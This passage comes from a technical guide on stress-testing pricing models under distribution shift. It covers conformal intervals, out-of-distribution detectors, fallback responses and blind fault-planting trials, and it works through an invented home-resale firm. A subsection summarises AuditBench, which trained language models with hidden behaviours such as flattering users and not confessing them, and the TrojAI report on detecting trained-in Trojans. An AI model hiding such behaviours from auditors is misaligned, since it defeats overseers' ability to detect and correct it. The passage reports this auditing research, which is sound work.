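| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |
| Gaussian process with conformal adjustment | 96% | 75% | 67% |

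The methods with the highest coverage also had the widest intervals, so their advantage may have little practical use. Coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the other two.

On the home-heating dataset, the tree-based methods failed in the same way as the invented firm's trees. They were trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25% and gave the same forecasts at 40% as at 25%, although actual heating loads were higher. Their prediction intervals contained the actual load 2% to 4% of the time. A conformal adjustment hardly helped because it widened the intervals only by an amount that had been right at 25%.

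Choosing settings by their score on familiar data did not help either. Improvements in that score had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with improvements in unfamiliar conditions.

For prices, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested models on Britain's day-ahead electricity auction throughout 2025. Prices above £200 a megawatt-hour were rare, with 30 such hours in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Three models had similar overall coverage but differed sharply in those 52 hours:

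| Model | Coverage, all hours | Coverage above £200 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR-QRA (a standard linear benchmark) | 89% | 6% | £37.40 |
| Neural network | 90% | 12% | £32.50 |
| Quantile regression forest | 92% | 71% | £36.60 |

Low coverage in the most expensive hours does not by itself show that a model's intervals are wrong. A perfect 90% interval would leave about 438 of the year's 8,759 prices above its upper end, and the 52 highest could all be among them. The forest's result is better evidence of a weakness in the other two models, because its intervals covered most of the spikes and were about as wide as theirs on average. The inputs must therefore have contained some information about when spikes would occur.

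Agrawal and O'Sullivan think the forest did better because it retains past spikes, while the neural network smooths them out. This helps only when something like a past spike happens again. The highest price was £430 in 2024 and £620 in 2025. The first price higher than any in the forest's training data could not have fallen inside its interval.

A shift can also leave intervals too wide. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the new cases were less noisy than the calibration cases, and coverage rose from 90% to 94.6%. Intervals 15% narrower would have been enough to keep coverage at 90%. Overly wide intervals might lead a pricing firm to turn down good purchases, but it would probably lose less than it would with intervals that were too narrow.

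### Weighting errors by the new conditions

One way to correct prediction intervals is to give more weight to calibration errors from cases that are more common under the new conditions than the old ones. As in importance sampling, each weight is the case's probability density under the new conditions divided by its density under the old ones.

The developer sorts the errors as before and adds up their weights, starting with the smallest error, until the sum reaches 90% of the total weight. The error at that point is the interval's half-width. The total weight includes the new home's weight, because its error is unknown and could be the largest. If the new home accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, the weights of the known errors can't add up to 90%, and the interval becomes infinite.

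Suppose slow months will account for 80% of the invented firm's future sales. The result depends on how many of its 99 calibration sales came from such months:

| Calibration sales from slow months | Weight of each | New slow-month home's share of total weight | Effective number of errors | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4% | 31 | Finite |
| 2 | 40 | 29% | 3 | Infinite |
| 0 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | None that the data can support |

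The effective number of errors is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which falls when a few cases have most of the total weight. In the last row, the old density is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Reweighting cannot fix this because there are no slow-month errors to weight. For the same reason, a coverage theorem in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires the ratio to stay below a fixed limit.

In Lawal and colleagues' tests, the weighted method returned infinite intervals for an average of 98% of cases on the five datasets that required extrapolation. This is the correct result, and a firm could treat an infinite interval as a reason not to bid, but the safeguard is unreliable because a developer has to estimate the ratio, and the estimate can be finite where the true ratio is not. On a dataset of concrete strength, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals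 contained the true value. Better estimates would not make the method much more useful. Under a milder shift, it returned infinite intervals for 26% of cases with estimated weights and 28% with exact ones.

Weighting also cannot correct for concept shift. If homes began to take seven months to sell while growth and the other inputs stayed in their usual ranges, all the weights would be close to 1 and the intervals would hardly change. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) proposes a method that combines weighting with other adjustments and tests it on 48 series, including inflation and energy data. Weighting accounted for only a small part of the method's reliability.

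### Adjusting the width as errors arrive

A firm can instead adjust its intervals after seeing how they perform. The simplest way is to recalculate the half-width regularly from the most recent errors. Another, adaptive conformal inference, changes the permitted share of misses after each result. *OmniST* (2026), a paper on forecasting at new sensor locations, credits it to Gibbs and Candès and gives the rule as:

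αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The update rule is αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where α is the target share of misses, αₜ is the share currently used to set the interval's width, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. If α is 10% and γ is 0.02, a miss lowers αₜ by 1.8 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a price inside the interval raises αₜ by 0.2 points. These changes cancel out when one price in ten is a miss. Over a long enough period, the share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of prices, even if the prices are not exchangeable.

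The rule can react only after the actual prices arrive. If growth falls to -2% in January, the hypothetical firm will not learn the resale prices of the homes it buys that month until May. By then, it will have bought another 1,000 homes using the old intervals. An electricity trader who learns each day's prices within hours can adjust much sooner.

Changing the width also does not correct the forecast itself. To cover 90% of homes at -2% growth, the half-width would have to rise from 4% to about 9%, and nearly all the resale prices would fall in the lower half of the interval. Agrawal and O'Sullivan adjust the two ends separately, which avoids much of the unused width in the upper half.

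Adjusting prediction intervals using recent data can work well on average. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a study of European electricity markets in which a feedback method raised coverage from about 74% to its 80% target. In their own tests, recalculating the adjustment from the previous 60 days raised the neural network's overall coverage from 89.5% to 90.0%. But coverage for prices above £200 rose only from 12% to 19%, because the method changed the intervals for every hour of the day by the same amount and could not widen only those where a spike was likely.

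Agrawal and O'Sullivan got a larger improvement by combining the neural network's and the forest's percentile forecasts, using weights fitted to recent results. The combined intervals covered 89% of prices overall and 65% of those above £200, and were hardly wider than the neural network's. The improvement in expensive hours came mainly from the forest's record of past spikes, so a firm should expect less from this approach in conditions with no precedent in its data.

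## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back safely

Interval width does not reliably show when a pricing system is handling unfamiliar inputs, so a firm needs another way to detect them. A detector compares new inputs with the training data, one case at a time or in batches. It raises an alarm when the inputs look unusual, though the price may still be right. The firm has to decide in advance how the system should respond to an alarm.

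### Detectors for a single case

A detector scores how unusual each case is, for example by measuring its distance from the training data. The tester could use the Mahalanobis distance from the average home or the distance to the tenth most similar home in the records.

A density model estimates how common each combination of inputs is and gives rare combinations a high unfamiliarity score. If a firm has bought only small flats and large houses, a good density model will flag a mid-sized home even if its size is close to the average.

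The score can also measure how much several models' predictions differ. The invented home-resale firm's five tree models wouldn't work for this, because their predictions are similar in a slump. Its tree and linear models differ by about 2% when prices fall by 1% a month, so an alarm set at a 2% gap would sound well before the tree model's error reaches 5%. But both models assume that homes sell in four months, so the gap would not reveal a slowdown in sales.

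The tester sets the threshold for any of these scores in the same way:

1. Set aside 1,000 familiar homes that the model and the detector have not trained on.
2. Score each home and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and put the threshold at the 950th score.
4. Flag every new home that scores higher.

This procedure controls how many familiar homes the detector flags, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test with photographs, every detector built on a model trained with labelled images accepted most of the unfamiliar images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A tester can estimate the miss rate for one condition by withholding examples of it from training, but the rate may differ for other conditions.

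### Unusual homes and wrong prices

Suppose someone offers the invented firm a converted chapel. The firm has never bought one, and the ceiling height alone would trigger a distance detector. An appraiser values the chapel at $300,000, and local prices are growing by 0.5% a month. The model forecasts a resale price of $306,045, and the chapel sells for $304,000. The detector correctly flagged an unfamiliar input, but the forecast was only 0.7% too high.

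Suppose the firm also buys an ordinary two-bedroom flat worth $300,000 according to recent sales. Its size, age, location and local price growth are all near the middle of the training data. A month later, a fire in another city makes buyers wary of the building's cladding, and the flat resells for $270,000. The forecast was 13% too high, but no detector that examines only the inputs could have flagged it. Buyers now valued the same features differently, which is called concept shift.

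Many detectors assume that this second case does not occur. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that they often treat the relation between inputs and outcome as fixed, and that many work only with neural networks for images and text. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did poorly at detecting wrong outputs.

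### The 2025 critique and the replies

Some researchers doubt that detectors can reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that rely on a model trained only on familiar cases. Some check whether a case produces unusual values inside the model, and others check whether the model has low confidence in its answer. Neither measurement establishes whether the case comes from a different distribution. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence.

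In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance between its internal values to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. A detector that used the groups in the invented firm's tree model would likewise miss a month with -2% growth, whereas one that used the growth rate itself would flag it.

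When a detector uses the raw inputs, irrelevant features also hide the relevant ones, a problem Li and colleagues describe. Growth of -2% is 3.6 standard deviations below the invented firm's average. A detector that uses only growth, with a 5% false-alarm rate, flags every home in such a month. If the tester adds 29 unrelated inputs, all independent and normally distributed, the Mahalanobis distance flags only about 36% of those homes. In the image experiments, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

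Across 14 image models, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Collecting more familiar data can make unfamiliar inputs even harder to detect, because it reduces the model's uncertainty about its parameters and therefore its uncertainty on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

A density model doesn't rely on a classifier, but improving it can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags both very high and very low values and has an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging only high values gives 0.92. A firm that mainly fears a slump should therefore have a separate alarm for low growth, even if it also uses a general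 detector.

A developer could instead train a detector on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that such detectors tend to do better than those trained without labels, provided the training data are complete and correctly labelled. Li and colleagues found that adding an "unseen" category worked only when the new cases resembled the examples in it, so a detector trained on simulated slumps might miss a boom.

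Theory also suggests that whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar cases depends on which ones are possible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect them reliably, however much familiar data it has. They add that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, in which one number of training cases is enough for every problem of a given type, from non-uniform learnability, in which the number can depend on the problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This is of limited help to a pricing firm, because it cannot tell how many cases its own problem requires.

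*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) largely accepts the critique but attributes some poor scores to a faulty benchmark, whose "unfamiliar" set included a category on which the model had trained. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so a tester should check for such overlap before rejecting a detector.

The evidence in the critique comes from images and text. A pricing system's inputs are easier to check because they are named variables, so a firm can test whether growth is below -0.5% without using a model. The critique applies more strongly to new combinations of many inputs, where no simple rule exists.

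### Tests on a batch of cases

A batch test can use information that a single-case detector lacks, because it compares a whole group of new cases with the old ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several versions of the two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of cases could have come from the same distribution. Their most successful version has four steps:

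1. Run the existing model on a set of familiar cases and on the new batch, and record the probabilities it gives to each possible answer.
2. For each answer, find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of its probabilities in the two sets. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. Convert each gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of answers. The division keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

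A pricing model gives a forecast instead of probabilities, so the tester could compare the forecasts and the main inputs. Rabanser and colleagues altered images of digits and objects, for example by adding noise or rotating them, and measured how often the test noticed:

| Size of shift | 10 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
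| Medium | 14% | 39% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 78% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Some of the shifts the test detected were harmless. When the new images showed familiar objects from different angles, the test raised an alarm, but the classifier was as accurate as before. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest finding the true answers for the most unusual cases in the batch and checking the model's predictions against them. A firm could have an appraiser value the 20 most unusual homes.

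*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes a way to detect harmful shifts directly. The method trains new models to agree with the original model on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch. The new models can easily disagree on cases unlike the training data, but if the training data determine the answers for the new cases, they cannot disagree much without also getting familiar cases wrong.

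The threshold comes from repeating the exercise 100 times on batches of familiar cases and recording the disagreement each time. The test raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of the familiar batches. A variant uses the entropy of the models' combined predictions, which is high when those predictions spread probability over several answers.

On tabular data from heart-disease patients in several countries, the entropy variant detected the shift in 45% of trials with 10 patients, 88% with 20 and 100% with 50. The two-sample test on the model's outputs detected it in 13%, 22% and 46% of trials at those sample sizes.

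Forced disagreement could also expose the flaw in the invented firm's trees. A tree trained to disagree could add a threshold at -1% and forecast any price for inputs below it, without changing any forecast for past sales. However, Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method only on classification and left numerical forecasts to future work.

*When to Trust a PFN* adapts the idea to tabular foundation models, using batches of 128 cases. The paper counts a shift as harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the better of two foundation models on each dataset, the new method detected six of seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time. It detected the seventh, in heart-disease data, 71% of the time.

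The new method was less successful at ignoring harmless shifts. On a bank-marketing dataset, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, it raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. Older methods were often worse. On an income dataset, 12 of the 15 older methods raised an alarm every time, even though the model became 9.4 points more accurate after the shift. The results may overstate how well the new method works, because the researchers chose one of its settings using data already known to be unfamiliar. However, a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

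Batch tests can detect concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, if they include the outcome. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used 20 artificial data streams in which only this relation changed. Tests on one column at a time detected nothing in four of the five types of stream, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data were made. Tests that compared inputs and outcomes jointly detected the change in all five types.

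They then altered outcome labels in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. When the changes affected roughly 5% to 10% of rows, the best test flagged 80% of the altered sections and 3% of the unaltered ones. When the changes affected fewer than 0.6% of rows, no test was reliable, even though each section contained about 2.75 million rows. The labels were artificial, so real changes in demand could be easier or harder to detect.

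The invented firm learns the outcome four months late, but it could learn about the cladding sooner by monitoring other owners' sales of similar flats.

The invented firm also can't treat 250 homes in one town as 250 separate pieces of evidence about the market, because they all have the same local growth rate in a given month. That rate might be 0.7%, while the records range from -0.5% to +1.5%, so a two-sample test on growth would report a large shift every month. Rabanser and colleagues left this kind of dependence to future work. The tester can check market-wide inputs against their recorded range and use the batch test for inputs that vary from home to home, such as size and age.

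### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 1 price in 1,000 is wrong, and a detector flags 80% of wrong prices (a rate testers could estimate by planting errors) and 5% of correct ones. Out of 100,000 prices, it would flag 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 correct ones. Only 80 of its 5,075 alarms, or 1.6%, would be right.

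If π is the share of prices that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong prices that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*]

To make half the alarms right without catching fewer errors, the firm would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08%. The same detector looks much better when errors are common:

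| Share of prices that are wrong | Alarms per 1,000 prices | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 58 | 14% |
| 10% | 125 | 64% |
| 30% | 275 | 87% |

The number of alarms is therefore informative even when each alarm is weak evidence. A manager who sees 275 alarms per 1,000 prices instead of the usual 51 should suspect a market-wide problem before anyone examines individual homes.

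An alarm that is right 1.6% of the time may or may not be worth investigating, depending on what an error costs. If the average error costs the hypothetical firm $9,000 and a review always catches the error, each review is worth about $142. That might pay for a short check by an employee but not for a full appraisal. If a wrong shelf price costs a grocer $20, a review is worth only 32 cents, so the response has to be automatic.

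A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it also catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of sound prices, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 20% of the prices flagged by both will be wrong. But only 64% of all errors will be flagged by both. Two detectors that use the same inputs will often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller in practice.

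### Choosing a response

**Refusing to price** suits a firm that can afford to lose the sale. The invented firm can decline to bid on a chapel, but a supermarket can't leave milk unpriced and would need to keep the last price that someone had checked. Ginsberg and colleagues build on a theory of refusal called PQ learning, which aims to keep this sum small:

share of familiar cases refused + error rate on unfamiliar cases

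An algorithm that refused everything would make no errors but would fail on the first term. As they added models in their image tests, accuracy rose on the cases where all the models still agreed, which suggests the disputed cases were the right ones to refuse.

**Widening the margin** works if the firm has some idea of how large the error could be. If prices fall by 3% a month, the tree model's forecast for a $300,000 home is $28,457 too high. The firm's $6,000 margin would cover part of that error, but it would still have to bid about $22,500 less to break even. Few sellers would accept, and those who did might know of a fault in the home. An insurer would widen its margin by raising its price instead of lowering a bid.

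**Capping the price** limits the damage from a single extreme forecast, as long as the cap does not depend on the same model. A home buyer could refuse to bid more than 85% of an independent valuation. A shop needs a minimum price as well, such as the wholesale cost.

**Buying fewer homes** protects the firm even if it can't tell which prices are wrong. If the invented firm held 250 homes instead of 1,000, its $9 million loss limit would allow $36,000 per home, so it could survive forecasts up to 14% too high, rather than 5%. A lower limit on purchases is therefore a good response to an alarm about the whole market.

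Sending the case to a person helps most when that person can find out something the model does not use, such as the condition of a chapel's roof. Someone who sees only the model's inputs and forecast has little basis for changing the forecast.

To choose a threshold for any response that takes prices out of automation, the tester can plot the remaining error rate against the share of prices still automated. They sort the test cases from most to least familiar, automate only the most familiar 95%, count the errors among them, and repeat this for smaller shares. The following figures are invented, for 10,000 test prices of which 200 are wrong:

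| Share still automated | Errors remaining | Error rate among automated prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 80 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 60 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 50 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 30 | 0.6% |

Removing the least familiar 5% of cases eliminates more than half the errors. After that the curve barely changes, because most of the remaining errors have familiar inputs, as the flat with the cladding did. By refusing more cases, the firm would lose business without making the automated prices much safer. If the firm had chosen the cases at random, the error rate would have stayed at 2% throughout.

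The tester should draw a second curve with the money lost on the vertical axis, since a few large errors can matter more than many small ones. The tester should also draw separate curves for each withheld condition and scenario, because a threshold that leaves 95% of prices automated in an ordinary month might leave none in a slump.

### When many alarms come at once

Reviewers can cope with alarms that occur independently, but a change in the market can trigger alarms on every home at once. Suppose the invented firm prices 1,000 homes a day and normally gets about 51 alarms. Its four appraisers can together review 60 homes a day, spending about half an hour on each home. If local growth then falls to -0.8% and the detector flags every home, the appraisers would have less than two minutes per home to review them all the same day. If they keep spending half an hour on each, 4,700 homes will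 be waiting for review after five days.

How the system handles the waiting cases then matters more than the quality of the reviews. If it automatically sends the original bid after 24 hours to give sellers a quick answer, nearly all the suspect bids will go out. If it waits for someone to approve a bid, the firm loses business but does not buy homes at prices nobody has checked. The firm could also limit the total number of alarms, for example by stopping automated bidding in the whole region after more than 100 in a day, so that the appraisers can examine the market instead of individual homes.

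If the firm buys 30% of the homes in a town, stopping could push local prices down further and trigger more alarms. Rejecting unfamiliar data can also cause harm, as it did when Interactive Brokers' price feed rejected negative oil prices. A tester should therefore run the fallback in the simulated market too, with a realistic number of reviewers and the main data feed switched off.

Managers under pressure to reduce alarms might let the detector update the range it treats as familiar. Suppose it accepts growth up to 0.2 points below its recorded range and adds each accepted month to that range. If growth falls by 0.2 points a month, it can go from -0.5% to -1.7% in six months without an alarm, and the tree model's forecasts will then be 5% too high. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that update themselves in this way and proves a limit on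 how well they can recalibrate without labelled cases. The invented firm should keep the detector's range fixed until it has checked the model against resale prices from the new conditions.

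## Measuring how many errors a stress test catches

The example in the previous section assumed that the detector caught 80% of wrong prices. A firm can measure the actual rate by planting known faults in copies of its pricing system and counting how many its testers find. The count should cover the whole procedure, from withheld conditions to alarms, because the firm relies on all of it together.

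### Detection power and false alarms

Detection power is the probability that a test flags an error of a given kind and size that is present, at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the test gives one verdict on each system, the two quantities are:

power(*k*, *s*) = P(test flags the system | it has an error of kind *k* and size *s*)

false-alarm rate = P(test flags the system | it is sound)

Testers must also run the test on sound systems to measure how often it raises false alarms. Otherwise, a test that flagged everything would score 100%. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a system that answers questions about a database and withholds answers that look unreliable. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. Checks that relied on a language model's judgment withheld 70% to 90% of the errors they were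 meant to catch. But the system also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers.

Power also depends on the size of the error. Suppose a tester at the invented home-resale firm compares a system's forecasts with valuations from a panel of appraisers, and the average gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the system is right on average, flagging average gaps above 3.3 percentage points gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and raising the threshold to 4.7 points lowers that rate to 1%.

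| True over-prediction | Chance of a flag, 5% false-alarm rate | Chance of a flag, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 2% | 26% | 9% |
| 5% | 80% | 57% |
| 10% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The same test catches 80% or 57% of errors at the firm's 5% tolerance, depending on the threshold, so comparing two tests is fair only at the same false-alarm rate.

A system whose forecasts are 2% too high is within the tolerance and so counts as sound, yet the test flags it 26% of the time at the looser threshold. A trial should include some sound systems with small errors like this, or it will show too few false alarms.

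*Silent error detection in numerical time-stepping schemes* (2013) reports a similar pattern in scientific software, where a detector caught large injected errors but had difficulty with small ones. According to the paper, this is desirable because large errors do more damage. In pricing, the damage also depends on how many prices are wrong. Over-predicting the prices of 1,000 homes by 5% costs the invented firm far more than over-predicting the price of one home by 15%. Stress tests should therefore vary the number of prices affected by planted errors as well as the size of each error.

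### What an overall score conceals

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted seven types of error in an artificial scientific literature, so that 15% of the records were wrong. A combination of checks caught 81% of the errors. It caught every unit or scale error and 96% to 98% of swapped labels, but only 78% of copied errors. Most of the errors it missed were types that produce plausible values.

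Almost any check would catch a forecast of $3 million for a $300,000 home, and employees would probably notice it anyway. A forecast of $318,000 for the same home looks ordinary, but it is 6% too high. If a tester plants many large errors, the overall score will be high even if the test misses every small one.

Averaging the scores for each kind of error keeps the most common kind from dominating the overall score, as it could if all the errors were pooled. *DeepMetis* (2021) reports that DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults in neural networks, calculates its overall score this way. The average can still hide a kind of error that the test never catches, so a report on a stress test should give the score for each kind.

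### Running a blind trial

A trial needs builders, who create the faulty systems, and testers, who do not know which systems are faulty. At the invented firm, it might go as follows:

1. The builders list the kinds and sizes of error they will plant, and the managers choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%.
2. The builders make 80 versions of the pricing system, 40 with a planted error and 40 without. Each error appears only in conditions that the training data lack.
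3. The builders check that all 80 versions do about equally well on held-out sales, and that each planted fault really produces prices outside the tolerance.
4. They number the versions at random and hand them over without saying how many are faulty.
5. The testers run the full stress test on each version, with the same limits on time and computing. They give each version a suspicion score and name the condition in which they think it fails.
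6. The builders set the threshold at a score that flags two of the 40 sound versions, then count the faulty versions above it.

An error should count as found only if the testers named the right condition, because with a 5% false-alarm rate they would flag about two of the 40 faulty versions by luck. The 5% rate is uncertain, since two flags among 40 sound versions are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

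The sound versions need the same handling as the faulty ones. If the builders trained the faulty versions on 15,000 sales and the sound ones on 20,000, the testers might tell them apart without finding an error. The builders can prevent this by removing 5,000 sales at random before training each sound version.

Testers cannot easily be certain that a version is sound. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a research programme on detecting Trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model. Some clean models had natural weaknesses that resembled Trojans, and these often caused false alarms. The invented firm would have a similar problem. Every version built on its tree model over-predicts when growth is below -1.7% a month, whether or not anyone planted an error, so a tester who flagged a "sound" version for this would be right.

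One solution is to run the trial in an artificial market. The builders write the formula that sets prices there, so they know the right price in every condition. Another solution is to use only withheld conditions, for which the firm has real sale prices. The artificial market allows more extreme conditions, but testers may do better or worse in it than in a real one.

Some of the sound versions should look suspicious. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could distinguish faulty checking software from data that were genuinely unusual. It included 15 unaltered batches of 200 files, some with statistics similar to those of the faulty batches. A pricing trial could include a version that correctly forecasts a steep loss for flats with dangerous cladding. The materials trial was made easier because every faulty batch had at least one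 count outside its normal range, so a pricing trial should also include faults that leave the summary figures looking normal.

### Three ways to create the errors

The builders can withhold a condition from training, as described earlier, and use the errors the model then makes. These errors are the most natural, and the firm can confirm them against sale prices, but the builders cannot choose their size. For example, withholding months with growth below 0.5% created no pricing error in the invented firm's tree model. Withholding every month with growth below 1% would make the forecasts 6.2% too high when growth was -0.5%, which is outside the tolerance, but it would also leave the model far fewer sales to learn from.

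Altering the model or its data gives the builders more control. They could add a rule that raises the forecast by 8% when the wait for a sale exceeds 60 days, or delete some of the training sales and lower the prices of others. The added rule would not change held-out scores if no home in the records waited that long. However, the builders may plant errors that are convenient to make or that they know the test can find.

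The third source is past incidents. A builder could copy Interactive Brokers' margin rule or the pricing rules of the two booksellers. These faults are known to occur in practice, but they are few, and testers may recognise a famous one. Old faults can also be hard to recreate. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites an attempt to reproduce faults from curated collections that succeeded for only 52% of them.

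### Blind audits of language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *AuditBench* to test methods of auditing language models. They trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

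An AI investigator then questioned each version without being told which behaviour that version had. At the end, the investigator made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each version and each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to generate varied passages for the target model to continue. But the improvement depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, depending on how the researchers had discouraged confessions. These figures imply a rate of about 31% on models trained on example conversations. A pricing firm should therefore plant each kind of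 error in more than one way, where it can.

The overall scores also hid differences between behaviours. When the investigator could read summaries from Petri, another auditing tool, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It found a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, but found excessive deference to users in 41, up from 17. Someone who saw only the overall scores would have discarded Petri and lost the improvement on deference.

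Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the investigator, which sometimes did not use the tools or could not separate their evidence from noise. This is a reason for a pricing firm to test its whole team, not only its software.

AuditBench lacks one part of the design, the sound models, because all 56 versions have a hidden behaviour. Its success rates therefore do not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a sound model, and the investigator had little reason to be cautious because it had ten guesses.

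### What 26 errors out of 40 can show

Suppose the invented firm's testers find 26 of the 40 planted errors, or 65%. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. If *p* is the share found and *n* the number planted, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96, and the result is about 50% to 78%. This calculation treats the 40 errors as independent. But suppose the builders planted eight errors in each of five conditions:

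| Condition in which the error appears | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Slow sales | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| A new region | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Unusual homes | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| A boom in new flats | 3 of 8 | 38% |

Errors in the same condition tend to be found or missed together. A tester who tries a steep fall in prices will probably catch all eight errors that appear there, and one who never lengthens the wait for a sale will miss most of the errors that need a long wait. If *m* is the number of errors per condition and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of errors is:

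*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

In this example ρ is about 0.38, so the 40 errors carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. With *n* at 11, the Wilson interval runs from 37% to 86%. This interval is probably still too narrow, because the estimate of ρ comes from only five conditions. If the tester treats each condition's share as a single observation, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 100%.

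Spreading the 40 errors over 20 conditions, with two in each, would be much more informative. Planting another 40 in the same five conditions would hardly help. The same applies to AuditBench, where the 64 runs for each behaviour involved only four models.

The wider intervals matter if the firm wants to predict how well its testers would do in a condition that nobody planted. If it cares only about these five conditions, the table is enough, and it shows that slow sales are the main weakness.

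The overall score also depends on how many errors the builders planted in each condition. If they had planted 20 in falling markets and five in each of the other conditions, the same testers would have found about 78% on average. No mix is neutral, but the firm could weight each condition by how much money it might lose there.

### Scoring on kinds of error that the test has not seen

Suppose the testers fix the weaknesses the trial revealed by adding scenarios with long waits and a check on new flats. If they then rerun the test on the same 40 errors and find 36, the 90% score is misleading because they designed the changes after seeing those errors.

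Keeping back individual errors would not solve this. If a team adjusted its test using seven of the slow-sales errors, it would probably catch the eighth as well, because the same scenario exposes both. The firm needs to leave out a whole kind of error at a time:

1. Remove all eight slow-sales errors.
2. Adjust the test's scenarios, checks and thresholds using only the other 32 errors and a set of sound versions.
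3. Run the adjusted test on the eight slow-sales errors and count how many it finds.
4. Repeat this for each of the other kinds, starting from the original test each time.

The last column of this invented table gives the result:

| Kind of error | First blind trial | Adjusted on all 40 errors | Adjusted without this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow sales | 2 | 7 | 2 |
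| A new region | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Unusual homes | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| A boom in new flats | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total** | **26 (65%)** | **36 (90%)** | **27 (68%)** |

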